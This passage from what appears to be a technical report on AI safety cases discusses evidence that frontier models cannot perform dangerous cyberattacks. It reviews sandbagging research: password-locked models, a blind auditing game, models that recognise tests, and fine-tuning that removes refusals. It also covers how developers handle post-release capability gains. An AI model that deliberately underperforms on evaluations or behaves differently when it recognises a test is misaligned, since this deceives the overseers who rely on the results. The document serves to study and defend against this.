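In the earlier table, 95% of incapable models and 5% of capable ones fail the good proxy. Without sandbagging, failing one such test multiplies the odds of inability by 19, and failing three multiplies them by 6,859. If the probability q that a capable model deliberately fails every test is 10%, the factors drop to 6.6 and 8.6. Extra tests cannot push the factor above 1/q, here 10, so a reviewer who started at even odds would still see at least a 9% chance that the model is capable.

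### Node C8.2 and the fine-tuning reply

Claim C8.2 of the cyber template is that the system did not sandbag, by which Goemans and colleagues mean underperform for strategic reasons, such as avoiding shutdown. In 2024 they thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of this, and they consider it less relevant to a case that covers only misuse. That is reasonable if the model underperforms everywhere, since it would then be no use to criminals either. But a model might perform at full ability once testing ends, or a user might bring out the hidden ability by fine-tuning.

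An ability can also end up hidden without the model intending it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mentions failed attempts to make a model unlearn a dangerous skill, and training that removes open refusals but leaves quiet underperformance. Neither is deliberate, so C8.2 doesn't cover them, but they count against the completeness assumption, C8.x.

The template's main support for C8.2 is supervised fine-tuning (E8.3) on some tasks, followed by a test on others of the same kind. Balesni and colleagues argue that a model that does well on the training tasks should find it very hard to feign inability on the rest. The argument has four side-conditions:

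- *The demonstrations are good enough.* They must come from someone at least as capable as the model would be if it tried. Solutions collected from a model that was itself sandbagging would not qualify.
- *The demonstrated method suits the model.* In an example by Balesni and colleagues, a model could solve physics problems best by writing simulations, but all the demonstrations derive exact answers. Training then steers it away from its better method.
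- *Training converges and generalises.* This is harder for tasks with many steps, because the model soon reaches situations unlike those in the demonstrations.
- *The model cannot resist the training.* Goemans and colleagues think it would need a sudden, large jump in ability to do so. Trends within a model family offer some evidence against such jumps.

Defeater D8.2 covers the first three conditions and D8.3 covers the jump. The template lists both without answering them, which a full case would have to do.

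### Experiments with a known hidden ability

Testers normally can't check whether fine-tuning brought out a model's full ability, because they don't know what the model could do at its best. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives this as the reason sandbagging is hard to detect. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding the ability themselves. They trained small models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters, to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. With the password, they could see what each model could really do, and they then tried to recover that performance without it.

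| What the testers used | What they recovered |
|---|---|
| Good demonstrations of code or mathematics | Nearly all of the hidden ability, often most of it from a single demonstration |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Most of it, after a few hundred examples |
| Good written critiques of faulty code | Much less than the full ability, probably because the model couldn't learn to imitate the critiques well |
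| Demonstrations by a weaker model | More than the weaker model's own level but often far below the full ability, however many demonstrations they used |
| Only a judgement of whether each answer was right | Most of it for code and critiques, but less for mathematics, where the model's visible attempts were too poor to learn from |

The fourth row matters most for an inability argument. Anthropic tested Claude 3's chemical, biological and cyber abilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their own result weakens what anyone can conclude from such a test. They expect the same problem when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating. The fine-tuning reply therefore gets weaker as models overtake the experts.

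The hidden ability was also unusually easy to reach, because the researchers had first trained the models to be good at the tasks. In a toy experiment, models that had the password rule from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Taylor and colleagues report that Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) built models that resisted some other elicitation methods, but that fine-tuning still recovered the ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes attempts to recover the ability in both kinds of model without the password, since a tester who knew the password would not need to elicit anything.

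### A blind detection exercise

In these experiments the researchers knew that there was something to find. Taylor and colleagues, from the British institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a game in which the testers did not know whether there was. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of about the same size had to identify which were sandbagging on tests of reasoning, coding, hacking, science and noughts and crosses. To win, the blue team had to give a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% for every sandbagger and at most 50% for every honest model. In the first phase it could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, and in the second it could also train the models.

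| Model | What it was | First phase (160 person-hours) | Second phase (80 person-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25%, wrong | 96%, right |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking | 93%, right | 49%, wrong |
| Maple | Honest, but switched languages | 91%, wrong | 49%, right |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92%, wrong | 92%, wrong |
| Yew | Honest copy of a small model | 95%, wrong | 95%, wrong |

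The blue team probably exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules rewarded extreme ones. Even so, the team wrote after the first phase that Cedar was the only model it was confident anyone should deploy. Cedar's deliberate mistakes looked like those of an ordinary weaker model, and the team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. Yew looked suspicious only because the team expected it to be stronger than it was. Transcript review is good at finding crashes and faulty tools, but this result suggests it adds little support for C8.2.

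Training worked much better. The blue team trained Cedar on a single correct solution per test, and its scores rose sharply. Oak went undetected because the team ran out of time before training it on a hacking task. Training it on other subjects had no effect on its hacking, which made the team less suspicious. After the game, training on one hacking demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points. A developer that uses fine-tuning as evidence for C8.2 therefore has to fine-tune separately for each dangerous capability, using demonstrations of that capability. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't raise any model's score.

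The 35-point gain was far larger than the 13 points Oak had been hiding, so the training must also have taught it something. Training also raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, even though Baobab was honest. These gains make it hard to tell which models were sandbagging. They don't weaken an inability argument, which needs the model's best score regardless of why its earlier score was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers focus on removing sandbagging, which was easier in their game than detecting it.

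C8.2 would be easier to support if it were weakened to: "After the model is trained on correct solutions to tasks of the same kind, sandbagging lowers its score on either suite by no more than 5 points." A developer could test its training method on models with a known hidden ability and report how much of that ability the method recovers.

There is little evidence for even this version. Training on one solution restored the full performance of both sandbaggers in the final game, but by the formula for clean records, two successes out of two are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. Both sandbaggers were also built from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags because of its own goals may be harder to unlock than one that researchers trained to do it, and they doubt that anyone could write model solutions for open-ended work such as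 research.

A simpler check for multiple-choice tests comes from psychologists, who use it to detect patients faking memory loss. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and will get 14 or fewer less than 1% of the time. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. A model that always picks the second option scores about 25%, the same as guessing, so the check would miss it. The check also doesn't work for capture-the-flag challenges, because guessing already scores practically zero.

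### When the argument goes in a circle

Balesni and colleagues list three ways to argue that a model isn't sandbagging: it is unable to, the testers would notice if it tried, or the testers have prevented it, for instance by fine-tuning. The first is itself an inability claim, and its evidence is normally another set of tests that the model failed. Balesni and colleagues note that developers can't use this argument when they are testing for the abilities that sandbagging requires.

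A model that fails a test suite for sandbagging may lack the ability to sandbag, or it may have the ability and be hiding it. Failure is about equally likely in both cases, so it is almost no evidence that the model can't sandbag, though a pass would show that it can. A further test of whether the model sandbagged on the first suite has the same problem.

If the evidence that a model cannot sandbag always comes from its own behaviour in tests, each set of tests needs another to show that the model did not sandbag those. This regress stops only when some evidence would look different if the model could sandbag. Balesni and colleagues give a trivial example of an inability argument that needs no tests. Anyone who knows how OpenAI's early model GPT-2 was built and what data it was trained on can conclude that it cannot process audio.

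Testers can start with an early model that is obviously too limited to plan a deception and take its scores at face value. If the next model is only slightly more capable and its scores continue the trend, they have some reason to trust those scores too. Balesni and colleagues propose testing at regular intervals of general capability and investigating any unexpected drop or plateau. Confidence falls with each step, so ten steps at 99% confidence each leave about 90% overall. The argument also no longer works once a model can sandbag.

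The leading models may well be able to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. Taylor and colleagues cite research in which frontier models matched their performance to that of weaker systems. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which researchers told models to aim for particular scores on a multiple-choice exam. Models with stronger reasoning and instruction-following were more prone to sandbag. An older model's full effort is therefore weak evidence that a much stronger successor will also try its best.

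Training records cover what happened before the tests, so they can be used to check whether the developer ever tried to make the model unlearn hacking, which can hide an ability by accident. Goemans and colleagues suggest tracking how pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text during initial training, changes with size across a model family. A model would have to resist training to distort that loss, which Balesni and colleagues thought might be far beyond the models of 2024. Because the loss measures general ability, it can help rule out a sudden jump but can't show that a model is unable to attack a power grid.

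Monitoring a model for signs of intent also depends on an inability claim, namely that the model can't plan to underperform without showing it in its written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues thought in 2024 that if a model could hide such planning, monitoring for sandbagging would be impossible with the methods then available. Reading the model's internal activity might help eventually. In the auditing game, a detector trained to recognise deception gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but it also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and was no help with Oak, and the blue team didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

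Evidence from fine-tuning also depends on an inability claim, that the model cannot resist the training. Resisting training is a different ability from failing a test on purpose, and probably a much rarer one, so the argument is at least not circular.

### Models that recognise tests

If a model cannot tell a test from ordinary use, it can hide an ability from testers only by hiding it from users as well. A developer could therefore support C8.2 by arguing that the model doesn't recognise the tests. That argument has become difficult to make. Taylor and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025, including Anthropic's own report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, as evidence that frontier models can recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently.

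The regress also applies to tests for this awareness, since a model could hide its awareness. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) assessed a set of these tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers thought the model's failures moderately supported the claim that it doesn't reliably show the behaviours tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the awareness that would matter in deployment.

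A model that recognises a test may still do its best. The chance q in the earlier calculation is roughly the chance that a capable model recognises the tests, multiplied by the chance that it underperforms if it does. If these are 90% and 2%, q is 1.8%, and failed tests can multiply the odds of inability by up to about 56. If the second chance is 20%, the limit is below 6. *Propensities Please* examines the second chance separately by telling the model that a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities would lead to its modification. It counts an answer as sandbagged only if the answer is wrong and another model, reading the full reasoning, judges the error deliberate. This method would miss deliberate errors that leave no trace in the reasoning.

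More realistic tests could lower the first factor, but a challenge that asks for a hidden string will almost certainly look like a test. A developer who concedes that the model recognises its tests has to defend the second factor, which concerns what the model would choose to do. C8.2 then rests partly on the claim that the model is trustworthy, so the argument is no longer purely about inability.

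## Gains from tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning after the test

A model that does its best in every test can still become more dangerous afterwards. People write better agents to run it in and connect it to new tools, neither of which changes its weights (the internal parameters that training sets), and they find cheaper ways to fine-tune it. Cheaper computing has a similar effect, because the data analyst's $1,000 then pays for longer runs. If a model gains 10 points on a test suite with each tenfold increase in tokens, halving the price per token raises the analyst's best score by about 3 points, even with the same agent and tools.

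The term s3 − s2 in the earlier equation represents these later gains. Because of them, an inability claim needs a validity window, which is the period and conditions for which the developer asserts the claim. The measured score plus all the allowances has to stay below the threshold until the window closes, so a longer window needs a larger allowance for later gains.

### How much fixed models have improved

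Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published results on ways of improving a finished model. Ten points on one benchmark may mean more than ten on another, so they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve the model equally. Most of the gains were above 5 and some were above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. For example, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, though GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and had used about 20 times as much training compute.

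A developer can convert such a factor back into points on its own suite if it knows how scores there rise with training compute. If each doubling has added 4 points across a model family, a fivefold gain is worth about 9 points and a twentyfold gain about 17. These are rough guides at best, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. Many gains are also specific to one kind of task. A calculator, for example, helps little with hacking. Developers now build some of these techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning and web browsing, into their models before release, so they shouldn't count those gains again.

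In a more recent result for a fixed model, Wei and colleagues spent under $36 to raise a hacking agent's success rate from 58% to over 81%. For a model that scores 12%, the same gain would mean a score of about 35% if it carries over in percentage points, 30% if it carries over as a ratio of odds, and 17% if it carries over as a ratio of scores. Because the experiment took place within one study, it shows how far a fixed model can improve but not how quickly people will improve it.

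To learn how quickly a model's capabilities improve after release, a developer has to test the same model at release and again six and twelve months later, each time with the best tools then available. A company with several older models could collect this data by rerunning its test suites on them.

### Choosing the window and the alert level

Suppose a developer has done this for four older models and found that, a year after release, they scored 6, 9, 11 and 18 points higher than at release (the figures are invented). The new model scored 12% against a threshold of 40%, and the developer allows 8 points for sampling error and 10 for the elicitation gap, as in the first worked example. This leaves 10 points for later gains. At the average rate of 11 points a year, the window could last almost eleven months. At the fastest rate of 18 points a year, it could last between six and seven months.

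The fastest rate is the more cautious choice, but the new model could still gain faster. If it resembles the four old ones, each of the five is equally likely to gain the most, so there is a 20% chance that the new model gains more than 18 points in a year. The developer would need records of 19 older models to bring this chance down to 5%. The new model may also gain more than its predecessors because it is newer, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained more from larger token budgets.

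A developer can also choose the window first and then work out the highest measured score it can accept. This is the alert level:

alert level = threshold − allowances for sampling error and elicitation gap − (gain per month × months).

| Window | Allowance for later gains | Alert level | Result for a model that scored 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.5 points | 17.5% | The claim holds |
| 6 months | 9 points | 13% | The claim holds by 1 point |
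| 12 months | 18 points | 4% | The claim fails |
| 15 months | 22.5 points | below zero | No score is low enough |

The window has to include the time it takes to react. If retesting the model and deciding what to do takes a month, a developer that wants to start a retest every six months needs a seven-month window. The alert level is then 11.5%, and the model fails.

A steady monthly rate is a simplification, because gains can come all at once when somebody publishes a new agent. If an 18-point jump is equally likely on any day of the year, a three-month window has a 25% chance of including it. The jump would raise the total from 30% to 48%, well past the threshold. Shortening the window makes a jump less likely but doesn't make it smaller. The developer therefore has to either allow for all 18 points from the first day, which would put this model over the threshold, or be able to notice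 the new agent and respond within days.

Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one considered hazardous. Company policies have adopted the idea without much detail. One policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* provides for more frequent tests or a different alert threshold if rapid progress makes the buffer inadequate. That policy scored only 25% for how it accounts for later enhancements, partly because it doesn't specify which enhancements or forecasts the company used to set the buffer.

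### Hosted models and open weights

All this assumes that the developer can act when the window closes. If the model is hosted, meaning it runs on computers that the developer controls, the developer can retest it with the new agent, look for misuse in users' requests, refuse suspicious fine-tuning jobs and switch the model off. If the model has open weights, which anyone can download, the developer can still retest it but can't recall the copies, and can only warn people about a bad result.

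An inability claim about open weights has to hold indefinitely. Any steady gain will eventually use up the margin below the threshold. At 0.1 points a month, a 10-point margin lasts a little over eight years. The developer therefore has to argue that gains will level off before the model reaches the threshold. It might instead argue that attackers will have better models by the time this one becomes dangerous, but that argument is about how much harm the release adds rather than what the model cannot do.

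Open weights also let people share expensive improvements to a model. Wei and colleagues distinguish the compute attackers use to improve an agent beforehand from the compute they use during an attack. Every attacker has to pay for their own attack, but only one person has to pay for an improvement if they publish the result. A data analyst can't afford a million-dollar training run but can download the resulting model. Even a claim that covers only data analysts must therefore remain true after hostile fine-tuning by much richer people.

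An inability claim can cap the amount of modification it covers, which partly replaces an end date. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, covered versions of a model fine-tuned with up to a set amount of compute. Wei and colleagues add that American tort law may require developers to consider foreseeable modifications. Developers can test a claim that covers, say, $5 million of fine-tuning, but that sum will buy more training each year if computing gets cheaper.

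### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible, a process they call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch.

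The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, with the same training software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. One round of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests and brought refusals close to 0% while largely preserving the model's abilities. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory protocols in which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept a harder, professional-level set for the final test.

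Wallace and colleagues then compared the results with those of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

- **Biology:** The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It remained below human experts at finding errors in protocols. On four external tests, it was about level with o3 on average.
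- **Hacking:** Training raised the score on professional-level challenges slightly, but within the margin of error, and the model stayed below o3. Supervised fine-tuning and a scaffold that chose the best of several possible next steps added no more than four points. On five cyber ranges, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

The argument for release was that the fine-tuned model is no more capable than o3 overall, and that o3 is below High. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those other models, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss adds. But they warn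 against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of releases could bring open models to High in small steps.

The study is better evidence about hostile fine-tuning than an ordinary test, because few attackers have training tools as good as OpenAI's. It is weaker evidence about later gains. Most hacking failures came from poor general skills, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon. Training on hacking challenges did little to fix these, but better scaffolding might. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and that more elaborate ones have helped in other studies.

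Cheaper computing could matter too. Wallace and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate on the professional set. At $10 per attempt, that is $3,670 per challenge, which the data analyst can't afford. If the price fell by three quarters, the total would be $918, which is within the budget.

The margin in biology also looks small. METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, describes o3 as close to the High threshold because it beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. A model slightly below o3 may therefore have little room for later gains before it reaches High. Outsiders can't calculate how much, because OpenAI has not published its criteria for High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them.

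METR's review does not close these gaps. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17, and OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR thinks OpenAI fully implemented five of the six most urgent and only partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for High. Nobody asked METR to consider an actor with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. That is one of the most likely ways for an open model to become more dangerous after release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft, but METR did not change its conclusions.

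### Monitoring, revision and withdrawal

In the cyber template, Goemans and colleagues deal with events after release under C2.2, the claim about novel attacks. Three items of evidence support it:

- *E2.1, monitoring.* The developer watches the system, its downstream use and new kinds of attack in general, with help from governments and organisations that share information about threats.
- *E2.2, a revision protocol.* A document attached to the safety case sets out how the developer will update the case when circumstances change.
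- *E2.3, an emergency protocol.* Another document explains how staff can quickly take the system offline if the case is failing.

C2.1, the claim about conventional attacks, needs similar support because its test results also go out of date. The developer could add a subclaim such as "If a published method adds more than 10 points, we will notice it within a week and retest the model within two more weeks."

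Barrett and colleagues turned these plans into a claim with a deadline, the seven-day sequence of detection, revision and shutdown described earlier. The deadline is useful only if little harm can happen before it. As an illustration, they argue that an AI-enabled attack won't cause losses above $1 billion within seven days of its detection, because no past novel attack has. This argument ignores damage done before detection. A new kind of attack may also differ from past ones in a way that matters, such as how fast it spreads.

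Defeater D2.1 is that harm could occur before monitoring detects it and the developer responds, especially when people use open models where the developer can't see them. Barrett and colleagues note that attackers try to avoid detection and sometimes exploit a vulnerability for a long time before anyone notices. If an attack goes unnoticed for 60 days, a developer that then meets both remaining deadlines takes the model offline on day 66. D2.1 is hard to accept as a residual doubt because the developer would have to estimate the risk from attacks that nobody can describe yet. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that monitoring failures do less damage.

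Defeater D2.2 concerns developers' incentives not to withdraw a model. Withdrawal costs revenue and disrupts customers who have built products on the model, while early evidence of harm is often ambiguous. A successful emergency drill shows that staff know how to shut the model down, but not that executives will order them to, so it doesn't resolve this objection.

Barrett and colleagues estimated the probability that each defeater holds by polling 50 experts simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The averages were 71% for D2.1 and 67% for D2.2, and both varied by only about six points between runs. The small variation shows that the method is consistent, but it doesn't show that the estimates are right. The estimates also apply to the template as published, before any developer has tried to deal with the defeaters.

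A developer can weaken D2.2 by setting the conditions for withdrawal before release and giving the decision to someone who isn't responsible for sales. It can also plan cheaper steps that executives are more likely to approve, such as closing the fine-tuning service. None of this helps with open weights, where E2.3 has no equivalent and E2.2 can only lead to a revised document.

### Events that end a claim early

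Some events remove the support for an inability claim before the period it covers ends, and others show that the claim is false. A developer can list both kinds in the safety case and say how it would respond to each.

| Event | Effect on the claim | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a method that adds more points than the developer allowed, for this model or a similar one | The allowance for later gains may be too small | Rerun the suites with the new method |
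| The developer adds tools, raises usage limits, cuts prices or opens a fine-tuning service | Users can do things that the tests did not cover | Retest before making the change |
| Somebody steals or leaks the weights | The developer can no longer withdraw the model | Reassess it as an open-weight model |
| Reviewers find broken tasks or a faulty human baseline | The score or the threshold is wrong | Correct the error and recalculate the margin |
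| A data analyst carries out the attack with the model's help | The claim is false | Withdraw the model or restrict access to it |

A retest can also change the window without ending the claim. Suppose the developer in the worked example retests its model after three months and finds that the score has risen from 12% to 18%. It had allowed for a gain of 4.5 points, but the model gained 6. The remaining margin of 4 points will last two more months at 2 points a month, so the claim ends five months after the original test instead of six or seven. The developer should also shorten the windows of any other models for which it assumed the slower rate.

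## Inferring a new model's inability from earlier models and trends

The last term in the earlier equation, s4 − s3, is the step from a tested model to its successor. Developers can avoid the term by testing the successor in full, but that takes a lot of elicitation work, and few want to repeat it for every version they release. They can instead argue that the new model isn't meaningfully more capable than one whose inability they have already established, or fit a trend to earlier models and argue that it predicts a score below the threshold.

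### Substituting one model for another

Goemans and colleagues use substitution to get from a capability to a test, but a developer can also use it to get from one model to another. In the first worked example, allowances for sampling error, elicitation and later gains brought a measured score of 12% to a total of 37%, against a threshold of 40%. Call that model A and its successor B. The block for B would contain:

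- **Claim:** "Until the end of August, B stays below 40% on the vulnerability-finding suite in every use open to a data analyst."
- **Argument step:** substitution of A for B.
- **Subclaims:** "Until then, A stays at or below 37% in every such use" and "B scores no higher than A on general benchmarks."
- **Side-claim:** "Two such models with equal general scores differ by at most 2 points on the suite."

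The 37% limit on A leaves room for B to be slightly more capable, which "not meaningfully more capable" allows in practice. If the developer had claimed only that A stays below 40%, a tiny improvement could take B over the threshold.

The side-claim is hard to support directly because few developers have enough pairs of fully tested models to measure the 2 points. Developers usually have to argue for it through several conditions.

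| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The developer trained both models in the same way | B had far more reinforcement learning on hacking challenges |
| B has no new tools or modality (kind of input or output) | B can read a screen and click buttons, while A could only type commands |
| General scores track the dangerous capability | B's hacking improves much faster than its general scores |
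| The general benchmarks are not saturated | Both models score close to 100%, which hides the difference between them |
| A's own claim still stands | Somebody has published an agent that lifts A above 37% |

When a benchmark is saturated, similar scores can hide a large difference in error rates. If model A answers 97% of the questions correctly and model B answers 98.5%, B makes half as many mistakes.

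The condition about A's own claim is the easiest to forget, since the company's attention has moved on to B. B's claim also expires when A's does. If A's claim expires in August and B comes out in July, B's claim lasts a month unless the developer retests A or B. A company that has withdrawn A from sale would still have to keep A's safety case up to date, and at that point testing B may be simpler.

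Unlike testing B, this argument can draw on A's record of real use, which may span a year. Goemans and colleagues noted in 2024 that earlier language models had not led to novel kinds of cyberattack. Such a record covers prompts and tools that no tester thought of. But most people used those models with safeguards on, which weakens the evidence, because an inability claim is about the model without them. The absence of known attacks is also evidence of inability only to the extent that somebody would have noticed an attack and traced it to the model.

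Lee and colleagues point out a related weakness in arguments that an AI system is "no worse than the baseline". Such an argument is only as reassuring as the case that the baseline is acceptable, and developers often use a baseline of existing people or systems that nobody has formally certified.

Testers can also conclude too easily that two models are equally capable. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 30 right. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from about 13 points in one model's favour to 13 points in the other's (somewhat narrower if the analysis pairs their answers by question). A model that is 10 points better could therefore still be reported as "not significantly better". The comparison needs an equivalence test, like the one described for human trials.

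### Inheriting a claim down a line of models

Suppose the developer compares each new model with the one before and releases it without full tests if it is at most 2 points better. B could then total 39%, which is below the threshold, and C could total 41%, which isn't. Nobody would notice, because C passed the same check as B. In general, if the rule tolerates an increase of ε at each step, the total after n steps can be as high as

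total for the tested model + n × ε.

With 3 points to spare and an ε of 2, the developer can inherit the claim once.

Errors in the comparisons also accumulate. If each comparison has a random error of about 3 points, the typical error after five steps is 3 × √5, or 6.7 points. But if every comparison is 3 points too low for the same reason, such as general benchmarks containing no hacking tasks, the error after five steps is 15 points. The rule also makes underestimates, the dangerous kind of error, more common among models that skip the full test, because a model whose score is too low by chance is less likely to look much better than its predecessor.

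Confidence falls along the line too, and 95% at each step leaves 77% after five.

Comparing every new model with the last fully tested one keeps the tolerance from growing. C would then be 4 points above A and would need its own tests. This stops errors from accumulating across comparisons, though each comparison can still contain errors.

An inability claim about one version of a model may not hold even for another version of the same model. Only the later checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training) of Claude Mythos Preview could finish the Cooling Tower range. AISI concluded that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what frontier models can do.

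### How companies decide when to retest

Most of the 12 company policies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describe dangerous capability thresholds that the company compares with its test results. A company's rule about when to run the tests therefore determines whether it has results to compare.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff normally assess a new frontier model in full before its first release outside the company. They compare it with Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They reassess a later version only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance that the company believes could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, staff compare the version with the last fully assessed checkpoint on characteristics such as provenance,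 size, modality and performance on general benchmarks. They may also run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests.

This rule uses the right reference model and covers several of the conditions in the table. Its weakness is that the lighter tests are optional. Without them, a version can inherit the earlier result based on its general scores, and the inability claim then depends on whether those scores track the dangerous capability.

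Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, to allow for models that reach a critical level before the next assessment cycle. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro gives the reasoning more openly. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular tests won't reach the critical level either. This inference needs the side-claim that no model will gain more within one testing interval than the distance between the two thresholds. The reviewers object that the company is working to improve many of the underlying abilities because they make its products more useful. They want developers to justify how long a case stays valid and to say what observations would invalidate it.

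This assumption matters less under the 2026 framework because a new frontier model normally gets its own assessment before release. It still matters for later versions and for models that only employees use. Google may also change an alert threshold when a model crosses it but seems far from the critical level. Moving the threshold closer to the critical level shrinks the allowance for the next model, so Google would need evidence that the old allowance was larger than necessary.

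Anthropic used to have a numerical rule. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed comprehensive tests if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had them. This meant either of two things:

- a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, meaning an improvement as large as four times the training compute would bring
- six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods since then, which the company counted in calendar time because it had no better measure

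A model below both limits needed no further testing, unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided otherwise.

In the earlier invented example, each doubling of training compute adds 4 points and better methods add 1.5 points a month. A fourfold increase in compute then adds 8 points and six months of better methods add 9, so a model just under both limits could score almost 17 points above the last tested one. With a threshold of 40% and an allowance of 18 points for sampling error and the elicitation gap, the rule is safe only if the last tested model scored 5% or less. Anthropic partly allowed for this by letting the officer cap further training at less than the usual fourfold increase when a model came out just below a threshold, and by including informal forecasts of how scores would change by the next round in the full assessment.

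Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer includes these numbers. Under it, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. The fixed schedule is an improvement, because small gains can't accumulate unexamined for years. But "significantly more capable" has no definition that an outsider could check, and the justification for a grouping would have to include all the side-claims above.

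A trigger can also depend on how much training the developer adds. In an illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the safety case includes buffers for a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and for additional training that uses up to 10% of the pre-training compute. Once the buffers are used up, the developer has to write a new case. Compute is easy to record but can be a poor measure of gains. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning can improve a model a great deal with very little compute.

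The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law, also covers models that are similarly safe to an earlier one. METR (2025) wrote a sample company framework based largely on the Code's safety and security chapter. It includes trigger points for lighter and full evaluations throughout development, safety margins, and estimates of when the company may reach higher risk tiers. A company that relies on similarity under rules like these again faces the problem of a line of models each judged similar to the last, and would need to name a fixed reference model with its own evidence.

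### Predicting a score from a trend

The trend argument is a calculation block. Its parent claim is about a date rather than a particular model:

- **Claim:** "Every model that we release before 1 September would score below 40% on the suite."
- **Argument step:** calculation.
- **Subclaims:** "Our latest tested model totals at most 25%" and "The score of our best model rises by at most 2 points a month."
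- **Side-claims:** "The trend will continue until 1 September", "The suite can still measure scores in this range", "Testers ran all the models under comparable conditions" and "The new models resemble those behind the trend."

If the latest test was in March, six months at 2 points bring the total to 37%. (Here the 25% includes the allowances for sampling error, elicitation and gains after release.)

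Published trends usually follow the best model in the world at each date. A company whose models lag behind can treat such a trend as a rough upper limit on its next model's score, but the leading company can't, because its next model will help determine the trend. These trends also leave out things a company knows about its own plans, such as whether it is about to use ten times as much compute. A company with enough models of its own would do better to relate their scores to compute.

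Testing models under comparable conditions can conflict with fully eliciting their capabilities. Newer models gain more from a larger token budget, so AISI's token cap probably causes its trend to underestimate both the length of tasks models can complete and how fast that length is growing. When AISI used a larger budget, the measured task length rose from about 2 hours to 14, which equals 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at 4.7 months per doubling.

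### What happened to the trends in 2026

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and in May AISI was unsure whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

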